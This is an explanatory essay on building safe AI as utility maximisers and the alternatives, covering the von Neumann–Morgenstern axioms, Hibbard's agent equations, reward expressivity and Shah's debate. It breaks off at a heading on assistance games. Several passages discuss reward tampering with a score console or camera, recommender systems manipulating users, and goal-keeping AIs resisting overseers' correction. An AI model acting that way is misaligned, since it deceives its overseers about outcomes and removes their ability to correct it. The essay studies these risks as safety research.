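# The case for building safe AI as utility-maximising agents, and the alternatives to it

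## What it means for an agent to maximise expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a number, estimates how likely each outcome is under each available action, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers developed the idea as an account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", which means choosing well given one's goals. Computer scientists later adopted the idea as a mathematical definition of intelligent action.

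Some AI researchers also treat it as a blueprint, proposing that developers build advanced AI around an explicit utility function so that people can know what the system is for and analyse its behaviour before switching it on. Others think such a machine would be unusually dangerous, or doubt that capable AI will resemble one. They have proposed alternatives, such as agents that are unsure of their goal, agents with incomplete preferences, and systems that pursue no goals of their own. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly due to the phrase "maximises a utility function", which can describe one particular kind of program or, on a looser reading, almost any behaviour.

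### The agent, its model and its choice rule

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), a book that argues for the utility-maximising design, uses a framework common across the field, in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment and receives an observation oₜ, each from a finite set. The history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) is the full sequence so far. Calling something an agent here does not imply that it has a mind, and Hibbard extends the term to animals and even plants.

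The agent also needs a world model, which is a function ρ that assigns a probability to every history. From it the agent derives forecasts of what it will observe next:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σₒ′ ρ(hao′)

Here ha means the history h followed by the action a, and hao means the same followed by the observation o. The formula gives o's share of the total probability of all the observations that could follow ha. In Hibbard's example, a self-driving car's action is to drive down a certain street, and the forecast is the probability that Bud's Diner then appears on the right.

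The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, higher for more preferred histories. Actions often pay off late, so the agent has to add up utilities over time. Hibbard includes a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, for the same reason that a firm counts a dollar of profit next year as worth less than a dollar now. Three equations then define the agent:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

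v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

π(h) = argmaxₐ v(ha)

The top line sets the value of the present situation equal to its utility plus the discounted value of the best available action. The middle line gives the value of an action as the average value of the situations it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The bottom line is the choice rule π, which selects the action with the highest value. The first two equations are defined in terms of each other, so the calculation branches like a search through a game of chess, alternating between the agent's best move and the possible replies. Here the replies have probabilities, whereas a chess player would assume a hostile opponent. The branching ends at the last time step if there is one. Otherwise, utilities n steps ahead are discounted by a factor of γⁿ, and the sum still converges to a finite number.

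In these equations, u scores the history at a single moment, while v is the running total, including the expected future. Hibbard points out that v is also a kind of utility function, and it is the one whose average the agent maximises when it acts.

### A missile-defence example

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, considers the design of a controller for Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. The goal "prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is insufficient because it ignores the cost of interception. Each interception uses two interceptors at $50,000 apiece. The incoming missiles are often crude and inaccurate, and one that will probably land in a field may not be worth intercepting. The controller therefore has to weigh expected harm against expected expense.

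Suppose, for example, that a missile does $2 million of damage if it hits a house and none if it lands in a field, and that interception works nine times in ten. Utility here is the dollar loss with the sign reversed, so the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss.

| Chance that the missile will strike a house | Expected loss if the controller holds fire | Expected loss if it fires |
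|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40,000 | $104,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $160,000 |

In the first row, firing costs $100,000 for certain and still leaves a tenth of the original $40,000 expected loss, so the controller does not fire. It fires in the second row. The two actions break even when the chance of a strike is one in eighteen, or about 5.6%.

The world model supplies the probabilities, and the utility function supplies the $2 million harm figure. Better radar can correct the probabilities, but radar data can't settle how bad it is to lose a house or how to price a life. If the designer doubles the harm figure, the break-even chance halves to about 2.8%.

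### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

It is not obvious that a single number per outcome can capture everything an agent prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 exactly when it can. They considered preferences among lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each. Write L ≽ M for "L is at least as good as M by the agent's lights". Their theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

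- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. A person may prefer the apple, prefer the banana, or be equally content with either, but may not simply lack a view, as many people do when they try to rank justice against mercy.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who ranks apple over banana and banana over chocolate ranks apple over chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Some weighted coin, paying an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, is exactly as good as a banana.
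- *Independence*: L ≽ M if and only if, for every N and every p above zero, a p chance of L with N otherwise is at least as good as a p chance of M with N otherwise. Someone who prefers apples to bananas also prefers a coin paying apple or chocolate to the same coin paying banana or chocolate.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences among lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The proof for a finite set of outcomes shows how to build u. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

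The scale need not run from 0 to 1. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no preference, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. To convert the missile controller's dollar losses to Hibbard's scale, divide each loss by the largest possible one, $2.1 million, and subtract the result from 1. In the first row, holding fire then scores 0.981 and firing scores 0.950, so the decision is the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a utility of "4.3" has no meaning on its own. Its meaning comes from the preference ordering that the whole function represents.

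The theorem describes what follows if an agent meets the four conditions. It does not show that any agent, human or artificial, does or should meet them, and the claim that rational agents must meet them needs separate arguments. The theorem also does not favour one set of preferences over another, since an agent devoted to human welfare and one devoted to paperclips can both satisfy the axioms. It takes the probabilities as given. A later theorem, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, but it requires further axioms.

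Hibbard thinks the first two axioms, completeness and transitivity, are enough for choosing actions. Any ranking of a countable set of outcomes that satisfies them fits some utility function, and a designer can then define the agent's preferences over lotteries by averaging the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by probability. This is correct, but the ranking alone does not determine the utilities. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 for apple, banana and chocolate express the same ranking as scores of 1, 0.1 and 0. If the agent must choose between a certain banana and a fair coin toss between the apple and the chocolate, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under both sets of scores, so the agent prefers the banana under the first set and the toss under the second. Somebody therefore has to choose the numbers for an agent that acts under uncertainty.

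### Explicit and as-if maximisers

A utility function may fit an agent's preferences even if the agent does not represent that function internally. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people have utilities in any deeper sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, while others regard it as only a convenient way to represent preferences. With a machine, one can at least investigate the question by asking how its builders made it.

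An *explicit utility maximiser* is a system built with a stored utility function and a procedure that picks the action with the highest expected utility. The missile controller is one if its designers write in the damage figures and have it run the calculation. An *as-if utility maximiser* is a system whose choices fit some utility function, whether or not it contains one. For example, a second controller might hold only the instruction "fire if the chance of a strike is above 5.6%". It would make the same choices as the first when faced with the same missiles, but it contains no utilities. Designers can change the first controller's priorities by editing the damage figure, whereas the second controller's single threshold combines the value judgement with the facts about interceptors.

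Almost anything counts as an as-if maximiser if we can choose any utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that only twitches. The creature perfectly maximises the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action follows the rule generating the twitches, and 0 to all other histories. The same method works for a rock, if lying still counts as an action.

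Real systems also fall between the two descriptions. Hibbard discusses a DeepMind program that learned to play seven Atari video games in 2013. It learned to estimate v(ha), the value of each action, from the game score, and then took the action with the highest estimate. So it used only the last of the three equations. It had no world model to look ahead with, and it learned its value estimates by playing.

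### What the numbers attach to

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, but writers define outcomes differently, and much of the later argument depends on the definition chosen.

An outcome may be a state of the world, such as whether the house is standing at the end of the day. This is closest to how people ordinarily talk about goals, but it also requires the most from the world model, because the agent never sees the state directly and has to infer it from observations. Utility can instead score the observations themselves, as Omohundro does when he defines it over the whole sequence of an agent's sensory inputs. This avoids the inference problem, but if the missile controller's utility depends on what its radar shows, a blank screen scores equally well whether the sky is clear or the radar has failed.

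Hibbard assigns utility to histories, which include the agent's actions as well as its observations. He reasons that this is the most general choice available to the agent, because the history is all the information it has about an outcome. Histories can record differences that final states often don't. Suppose the controller's designers want it to fire only after a human operator consents. Unless some record survives, the town may look identical that evening whether or not anyone asked the operator, but the two histories differ and can be given different utilities. Still, two situations that would produce exactly the same actions and observations must receive the same utility, however different they are for the people in them.

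Utility over histories is so general that saying an agent maximises it rules out no behaviour, as the twitching creature shows. The claim that an agent maximises utility over states of the world a year from now is much stronger, and an observer can use it to make predictions about the agent.

### Reward

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called the reward at each step, and training pushes the system to increase that number. In the framework above, reward arrives from outside as part of the observation, and a reward maximiser is the special case in which u(h) equals the latest reward. Hibbard treats reward as part of the environment, and so part of the problem the agent has to solve, whereas in the design he favours the utility function is part of the agent and designers use it to state what they want. Reward also differs from utility in that a system trained with rewards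 need not represent reward or aim at it.

The two notions also differ in what they can express. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis", that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If an agent's preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the rise in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on the entire past, whereas practical learning methods rely on rewards that depend only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues proved that the hypothesis holds with these simpler rewards only if preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Without discounting, this axiom requires that an agent with an even chance of either of two histories be indifferent to which of them an extra step precedes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains a similar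 result, that summed rewards suffice only if preferences satisfy an additivity condition as well as the original four axioms.

Some simple goals fail the test. Abel and Ho report a theorem that every finite environment of the standard kind has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward can express. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and each room has a left and a right button. Its designer accepts left in both rooms or right in both, but not a mixture. Together, the two uniform policies press each button in each room once per cycle, and so do the two mixed policies, so the two pairs earn the same total reward. The uniform policies therefore cannot both score higher than both mixed ones. A utility function over histories can express this goal by giving 1 to histories in which the buttons match.

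### AIXI and the limits of computation

The purest version of the framework is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of its environment. Its world model consists of every program that would have produced the observations so far in response to the actions so far. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations dominate. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Because it maximises an external reward, it does not cover agents with other goals. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Some programs in the model stop making predictions after a finite time, so the extension also requires a rule for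 what utility to give a history that breaks off.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the programs that fit the history requires knowing which candidates will eventually produce an output and which will run for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. The case for AIXI as the ideal agent is also weaker than it once looked. Hutter had proved it Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments. It also gives examples in which AIXI behaves very badly because of an unlucky choice of the programming language used to measure program length.

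With a known, finite world model, an agent no longer has to consider endless programs, but the calculation can still be too large to carry out. Omohundro estimates that straightforward exact maximisation takes about N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations, for N time steps, S possible inputs and A possible actions. With ten inputs, ten actions and twenty steps, that comes to 2 × 10⁴¹ operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second about six million billion years. Practical systems therefore shorten the calculation by looking only a few steps ahead, ignoring most of the options, or learning estimates of value, as the Atari program did. Two explicit maximisers with the same stored utility function can act differently if their builders chose different shortcuts.

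## The case for building AI as a utility maximiser

Hibbard's argument for the design begins with Google's self-driving car of 2014. Engineers could list most of the situations the car would meet on the road and write down how it should respond. For example, if it was about to turn right and a cyclist was coming up on that side, it should wait. They could do this because the car's model of the world covered only a small part of what they knew. It included streets and speed limits, but nothing about the offices where the passengers worked.

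Hibbard then imagines a company called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with a talking electronic companion and connects all the companions to one central AI. The AI learns a model of who influences whom from its dealings with billions of people. No engineer designed this model, and he thinks no human brain could hold it, just as nobody can work out the square root of a billion-digit number in their head. The engineers therefore cannot add a safeguard for each situation it describes.

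The chief executive might resort to a simple instruction such as "maximise profits". The AI would then do whatever pays, including harm that it could hide from the courts. Adding "but don't harm anyone" raises the question of whether harm includes hard bargaining, political lobbying or selling people things they don't need. Too much generosity would bankrupt the company, which would harm the shareholders. The executive would have to understand the model to settle such questions case by case. Hibbard concludes that the instructions must themselves rank every outcome, including ones nobody has thought of, and proposes a utility function to do this.

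### The police robot

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Hibbard describes a police robot that sees a gunman aiming at a victim. Shooting would injure a human, and doing nothing would allow one to come to harm. Ranking the laws doesn't help, because both harms fall under the first law. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) makes the same point about conflicts within a single rule, and adds that a list of rules may not cover some situations.

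Hibbard has the robot score the outcomes instead. Each of the two people may end up unhurt, wounded or dead, which makes nine outcomes. The victim adds 0.8 to the score if unhurt, 0.4 if wounded and nothing if dead. The gunman adds 0.2, 0.1 or nothing. Hibbard then supposes a probability for each outcome under each action. Added up for each person, his figures are:

| | If the robot shoots | If it holds fire |
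|---|---|---|
| Victim unhurt | 89% | 10% |
| Victim wounded | 3% | 20% |
| Victim dead | 8% | 70% |
| Gunman unhurt | 10% | 100% |
| Gunman wounded | 20% | 0% |
| Gunman dead | 70% | 0% |
| Expected utility | 0.764 | 0.36 |

Shooting earns 0.724 on the victim's account and 0.04 on the gunman's. Holding fire earns 0.16 and 0.2. The robot therefore shoots.

The robot can resolve the conflict by arithmetic only because someone has already decided that the victim counts four times as much as the gunman. If each counted for 0.5, shooting would score about 0.55 and holding fire 0.60, so the robot would let the gunman fire. On these probabilities, the shot does slightly more harm to the gunman than it prevents to the victim, so the robot shoots only if the victim's weight is above about 0.53. Hibbard's other assumption, that a wound is half as bad as death, hardly matters, because this threshold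 stays about the same wherever the designer places a wound between death and no injury.

The table also has no entry for the possibility that the man with the gun is an actor or a plain-clothes officer. If he is harmless, the victim is safe whatever the robot does. But if he still counts for only 0.2, the robot will shoot him even when there is a 70% chance that he is harmless. A sensible designer would give an innocent man more weight, but would have to think of the case first. A utility function scores every outcome, but it can only take account of the features that a person or a learning process has put into it.

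A defender of the design can reply that we found these faults by reading the table. We could calculate exactly where the decision flips and see which assumption it depends on, and the designers could then argue about whether 0.8 is right. This would be much harder with a robot that had learned whether to shoot from thousands of training examples. I think being able to inspect the decision this way is the best thing about the example. It matters more than the claim that numbers resolve conflicts, since a coin toss would resolve them too.

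### Who chooses the numbers

A utility function written in words would have some of the same problems as a rulebook. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hibbard illustrates the ambiguity of rules with a case then before the US Supreme Court, in which the justices had to decide what the four words "established by the state" meant in a health-care law of 363,086 words. A designer who assigns 0.4 to "victim wounded" also has to define who counts as a victim and what counts as a wound, because the number only settles how much that consideration weighs against others.

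Hibbard accepts that people cannot adequately write down their values, and he would have the AI learn them statistically from people. His hand-made table is only an illustration. Muehlhauser and Helm also want a utility function, and they show how badly a simple one could go wrong. A very powerful machine that maximised pleasure might fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single blissful experience. One that minimised suffering might painlessly kill everyone. They recommend looking to theories that define the right values as those people would hold under ideal conditions. The people who make this case therefore think a utility function is the right form for an AI's values, even though we don't yet know what it should contain.

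### Does choosing require a complete ranking?

Hibbard makes the stronger claim that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose at all. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions, like a voter who knows nothing about either candidate. An agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has no favourite among the three. He concludes in the MIRI interview that by studying utility maximisers, researchers cover every case in which an AI can decide.

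An agent needs a procedure for choosing, but that procedure need not be a preference between every pair of options. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana and to chocolate can take the apple without having any view about which of the other two is better. If it has no view about which of two options is better, and prefers no other option to either, its program can pick the one listed first.

The claim about transitivity is also too strong, although an agent with circular preferences does have the problem he describes. Suppose a delivery robot prefers faster routes but treats differences of less than a minute as ties. Its three routes take 10 minutes, 10.6 minutes and 11.2 minutes. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the robot prefers the first to the third. No utility function fits these preferences, because the two ties would give all three routes the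 same utility. Yet whichever routes are open, the robot can always choose one that is not worse than any other.

Hibbard's book has a better argument for completeness. He points out that societies constantly compare things that some people consider incomparable, such as one person's pain and another's pleasure, for example when they decide how much to spend on health care and schooling. If people leave gaps in what they tell a powerful AI, something else will settle those cases, perhaps the order of a list or an accident of training. Designers therefore have a reason to fill the gaps that matter and to decide what the system should do about the rest. It could, for example, stop and ask.

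### Rules as utilities over histories

Hibbard argues that a utility function can penalise a lie itself, since histories record actions as well as consequences. This is his reply to the familiar complaint that utilitarian ethics permits lying and stealing whenever the consequences are good enough. The designer lowers the utility of each history according to the number and severity of the rules that the agent breaks in it. To make the police robot reluctant to kill, the designer could subtract a fixed amount from every history in which its shot kills someone. Shooting leads by 0.404 in expected utility and kills the gunman 70% of the time, so any deduction above about 0.58 makes the robot hold fire.

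Engineers can already write many such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express the rule that a missile controller must not fire until an operator consents. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats such a formula as an objective by scoring each policy on the probability that the formula is satisfied. This probability is an expected utility, with utility 1 for histories that satisfy the rule and 0 for the others.

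Asimov's order of priority is harder to translate into a utility function. The first law should outweigh the second however small the risk of harm. Suppose that disobeying an order lowers utility by 1 and harming a person lowers it by 1,000. The robot will refuse an order that carries a 1% risk of harm, since the expected loss from harm is 10, but it will obey if the risk is one in 2,000. If the designer raises the penalty for harm to a million, the robot will still obey when the risk is below one in a million. Absolute priority violates the continuity axiom, so no single-number utility function can represent it once risks can be arbitrarily small. Giving up absolute priority may not matter much, since a robot that had it would probably refuse to carry a bowl of hot soup across a room in case it scalded somebody.

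A utility function over histories also can't capture a cap on probability. Suppose a drone must keep the risk of hitting anyone to 1% or less, and must otherwise deliver as fast as it can. It prefers a slow route with no risk to a fast one with a 2% risk. Now suppose it first tosses a coin and stays on the ground if the coin lands tails. The fast route then carries an overall risk of only 1%, which is within the limit, so the drone prefers it. The independence axiom forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, and show that goals of this kind can also break the continuity axiom. The problem arises because the cap applies to the whole distribution of possible histories, while in any single history the drone either hits someone or doesn't.

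Requirements to act at random cause trouble for a similar reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no reward based on the latest step can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Utilities over histories can't do it either, because a random mixture's expected utility is an average of those of the policies in it, which can't exceed the highest of them. If a hospital wanted a machine to allocate a kidney by fair lottery, giving the kidney straight to one of the patients would score at least as well as the lottery. The hospital could get round this by having the machine make a visible draw, which becomes part of the history, and penalising it for ignoring the result.

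Hibbard is right about rules that forbid particular courses of events, including the ordinary rules against lying, stealing and acting without permission. But he is wrong if he means every rule a person might want an AI to follow.

### What step-by-step rewards can express

Utilities over whole histories are also hard to compute with. Practical methods instead use step-by-step rewards, called Markov rewards, which can express much less. The two rooms with matching buttons were one example of this limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives another, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward can express this either, for much the same reason. If always going left and always going up both earn the most, an agent that switches between them can earn just as much.

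These failures also occur in randomly chosen cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. The failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Markov rewards could express more of the sets when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest, not equally good.

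The same paper also gives an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a fully specified environment, and either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. In a test on a small grid with a fire in it, the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A learner trained on the constructed reward quickly found one of these policies. A learner trained on the conventional reward (+1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the fire) learned slightly different behaviour.

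However, the algorithm needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible by a reward in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. This is a serious limitation for an AI that will work in places its designers have never seen. A preference over histories has an advantage here because it ranks courses of events without referring to the environment that produces them.

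Memory can remove some of the other limits. If the grid agent's state includes the direction of its first move, a reward for the latest step can penalise any step in a different direction. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that keeps such a record. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says it holds just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, so that standard learning algorithms still work. In one example, the final reward depends on whether the agent collected gold or platinum earlier.

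According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines cannot express requirements over an infinite sequence, such as returning to base again and again for ever, while linear temporal logic can. Other researchers use several rewards at once. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. But Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power comes from breaking at least one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a designer who uses such a reward has given up expected-utility maximisation in the usual sense.

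Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, and found none that was both among the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. One of the 17 lets the designer assign any number to any complete history, which is essentially Hibbard's proposal, and they describe objectives of this sort as generally intractable. In their 2026 survey, Abel and Ho similarly treat the choice of a goal representation as a trade-off between what it can express and how easily a system can compute with it. Engineers therefore cannot get a machine to follow every rule that Hibbard can write in theory. To build a workable system, they will have to simplify the utility function or approximate the search for the best action, and they should check that the system still follows the rules.

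### Why Muehlhauser and Helm set reward learners aside

Most practical systems of this kind learn from rewards, but Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly exclude reinforcement learners whose only goal is to maximise expected reward. They have in mind "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", and they give two reasons for this choice.

First, a reward maximiser may seize control of its own reward. Suppose the missile controller's reward comes from a console on which an officer enters how well the town has been defended. If the controller can enter the top score itself, it gets the full reward even if every house is destroyed. A controller whose utility function counts intact houses gains nothing by doing this, because it judges plans by forecasting their results, and it would forecast that changing the score does not protect the houses. This advantage depends on the utility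 function referring to the houses themselves. If it refers to the camera image of the houses, the controller can gain by tampering with the camera. Hibbard discusses this problem at length and proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world rather than directly in terms of its observations.

Their second reason is that a reinforcement learner may be unable to become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. I find this less convincing, because any problem with self-modelling would affect both designs. The simplest mathematical models of reinforcement learning place the agent outside its environment, but so does the utility-maximising framework that Hibbard starts from. He has to modify it in a later chapter to deal with agents that are part of the physical world.

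### Keeping goals apart from beliefs

The controller example depends on the utility function being separate from the world model. Advocates also value this separation because it lets a designer combine one agent's learning method with another's goals. Hibbard suggests doing this with AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, by keeping its method of learning about the world and replacing the reward with a utility function that expresses ethical preferences.

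The separation should also let an agent learn without changing its aims. When a runner who wants to avoid injury learns that stretching helps, she starts to stretch, but her goal stays the same. Abel and Ho, who use this example, call the ability to combine goals with new knowledge "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior".

They also explain why it is better to edit goals than behaviour. Suppose a rat wants to reach a big piece of cheese and pick up a small blue piece on the way, so it detours to one side. In another situation, it wants the big piece and a small pink one, so it detours to the other side. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight ahead and miss both small pieces. If we combine the goals first and then work out the best route, it collects all three pieces. Similarly, a designer who wants a police robot to protect bystanders as well as the victim can add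 the bystanders to its utility function and let it recalculate. Blending the movements of a robot that protects victims with those of one that protects bystanders might protect neither.

The separation is less clean than it looks in the equations, though. A utility function that refers to victims needs something in the world model that corresponds to victims. Hibbard expects an advanced AI to learn its own model, which may keep changing as the AI learns. If the AI starts dividing up the world differently, somebody or something has to identify the victims again in the new model. The goal can then go wrong even though nobody has edited it. An explicit design does make it obvious that the utility function depends on the model in this way and that the connection needs checking.

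### Analysis before building, and inspection afterwards

If three equations define an agent, researchers can work out what it would do before anyone is able to build it. Hibbard spends most of his book doing this. The computer scientist Michael Littman thought such work premature, and compared it to trying to engineer airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". In the MIRI interview, Hibbard answers that the first car designers already knew a good deal about the dangers, because they knew that a car would carry people at speed and need a concentrated source of energy, and they had seen carriage accidents and fires. AI researchers likewise know that a useful AI will have detailed knowledge of individual people, and that nobody will be able to check everything it does. He adds that no single car carries all of humanity, and that people had time to notice the slower harms of cars, such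 as pollution, but may have less time with AI.

I think Hibbard is right, at least about whether the work was worth starting. The console example shows that reasoning alone can reveal a serious fault in a class of designs. But the analysis applies to a real machine only as far as that machine resembles the one in the equations. Hibbard argues that real machines will resemble it because every AI able to decide is a utility maximiser, but the delivery robot shows that this argument fails. Even where some utility function fits a system, it may be too complicated for anyone to draw conclusions from it.

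A related argument is that some kinds of finished system are easier to understand by inspection than others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bank whose software approves fewer and fewer black applicants even though it has no access to their race. If the software is a complicated neural network, it may be almost impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which applies a series of explicit tests, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

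They think people will have to inspect a general-purpose AI's aims, because people will not be able to predict its actions. Their example is Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have told it the right move in every position. There were far too many positions, and a program that only repeated its programmers' moves could play no better than they did. The programmers did not know how Deep Blue would respond to a particular attack on its king, but they had good reason to expect its moves to lead towards a win, since it searched for moves that did so.

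Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast this with a toaster, whose purpose exists only in the mind of its designer, so a cloth put in it may catch fire. To avoid harm in situations its designers never imagined, a machine has to forecast the consequences of its possible actions and choose among them accordingly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that "we must verify what the system is trying to do". With such a machine, people could do this by examining the design to check that it was searching for solutions they would regard as ethical, although they couldn't tell which solution it would find.

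They compare the result to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that it is very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but see no other possible guarantee for a general intelligence. The assurance was credible for Deep Blue partly because the rules of chess define winning exactly. There is no comparable definition of a solution that is good for people.

This makes it hard to combine Hibbard's proposal with theirs. A short utility function written by hand is easy to inspect, but Hibbard, Muehlhauser and Helm all think it would misrepresent human values. A function learned from large amounts of human behaviour might represent them better, but it could be as hard to read as the bank's neural network. The auditor would know where the goal was stored and could test it separately from the rest of the system, which would be useful, but much less useful than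 being able to read what the goal is.

### Three advantages, and Shah's answers

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even a superintelligent AI need not pursue goals, and that researchers should look for designs that don't. One reader replied with three advantages of goal-directed agents that other designs might struggle to match. The reader was defending all agents that choose actions by how well the expected consequences serve a goal, not only explicit utility maximisers.

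The first advantage is that a body of theory about such agents already exists, and researchers might one day use it to establish rigorously whether an agent is safe. The main alternative the reader had in mind was a theory of AI that remains open to human correction, which researchers would have to develop almost from nothing and which might not be possible. Shah answered that he would prefer a formal solution, other things being equal, but doubted that there was time for one and thought an adequate informal solution would very probably do. The reader added that theory also helps people think more clearly when they reason informally. Shah strongly agreed, and called the lack of theory the biggest drawback of trying to build agents without goals.

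The second argument is that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free". An agent that searches for the best way to achieve a goal is useful by its nature, whereas a designer who gives up goals has to find usefulness and safety somewhere else. The efficiency isn't computational, since exact maximisation takes far too much computation in all but small problems. Competition may then push the design back towards goal-directed behaviour. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient once we count that risk. If developers could be persuaded that the risk was real, alternatives would not need to be as efficient to compete. He still considered the argument significant, rightly, because a firm may keep the profits from a risky system while everyone shares the danger. But the argument favours any system that pursues goals effectively, whether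 or not its designers wrote down a utility function.

The third advantage is that the AI would depend less on fallible humans. The alternatives mostly keep people in charge of the system as it runs, and those people may be manipulated, change their values for the worse or fail to cooperate. Shah asked where the goal would come from if not from the same people. The reader suggested that the AI could defer to idealised humans (people as they would be after better reflection), follow a general procedure for resolving philosophical questions, or pursue values that people had specified explicitly.

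Shah thought that an AI without goals of its own could use the first two just as well if its human overseers told it to. The third, explicitly specified values, would still be human values and contain human mistakes. The reader agreed that a procedure for philosophical questions would help both approaches about equally, but still thought that deferring to idealised humans favoured a goal-directed AI. Real overseers might be corrupted before they gave the instruction to defer, and an AI that had the goal from the beginning would not need the instruction. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI could solve the problem this way, and that it was unclear whether an AI without goals could.

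That is a real advantage, but an AI that keeps its goal whatever its overseers later say will resist honest overseers who have found a mistake in the goal as well as corrupt ones. Building it this way would be worthwhile only if the designers were more confident of getting the goal right at the start than of keeping the overseers trustworthy afterwards. The reader did not claim that designers should be, and said that the two approaches seemed about equally unpromising overall.

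## The case for maximisers that are unsure of their goal or limited in effort

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks designers will hardly ever get a machine's goal right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and build a machine to achieve it. He illustrates how this can go wrong with the software that selects posts on social media. Its objective is usually to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that it learns to change users so that their clicking becomes easier to predict. A more capable machine with a fixed objective would also acquire resources and resist interference.

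Russell still proposes building maximisers, but with a different objective. He sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them.

Russell points out that a maximiser's uncertainty about its objective affects its behaviour only when more evidence about that objective may arrive. Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to fell an old apple tree. There is a 70% chance that the owner would welcome the extra light, which would make felling the tree worth +10 to her, and a 30% chance that she loves the tree, which would make felling it worth −20. Leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot can learn nothing more, it can average the two possibilities, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and it fells the tree, just as it would if it were certain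 that felling was worth 1.

### Assistance games

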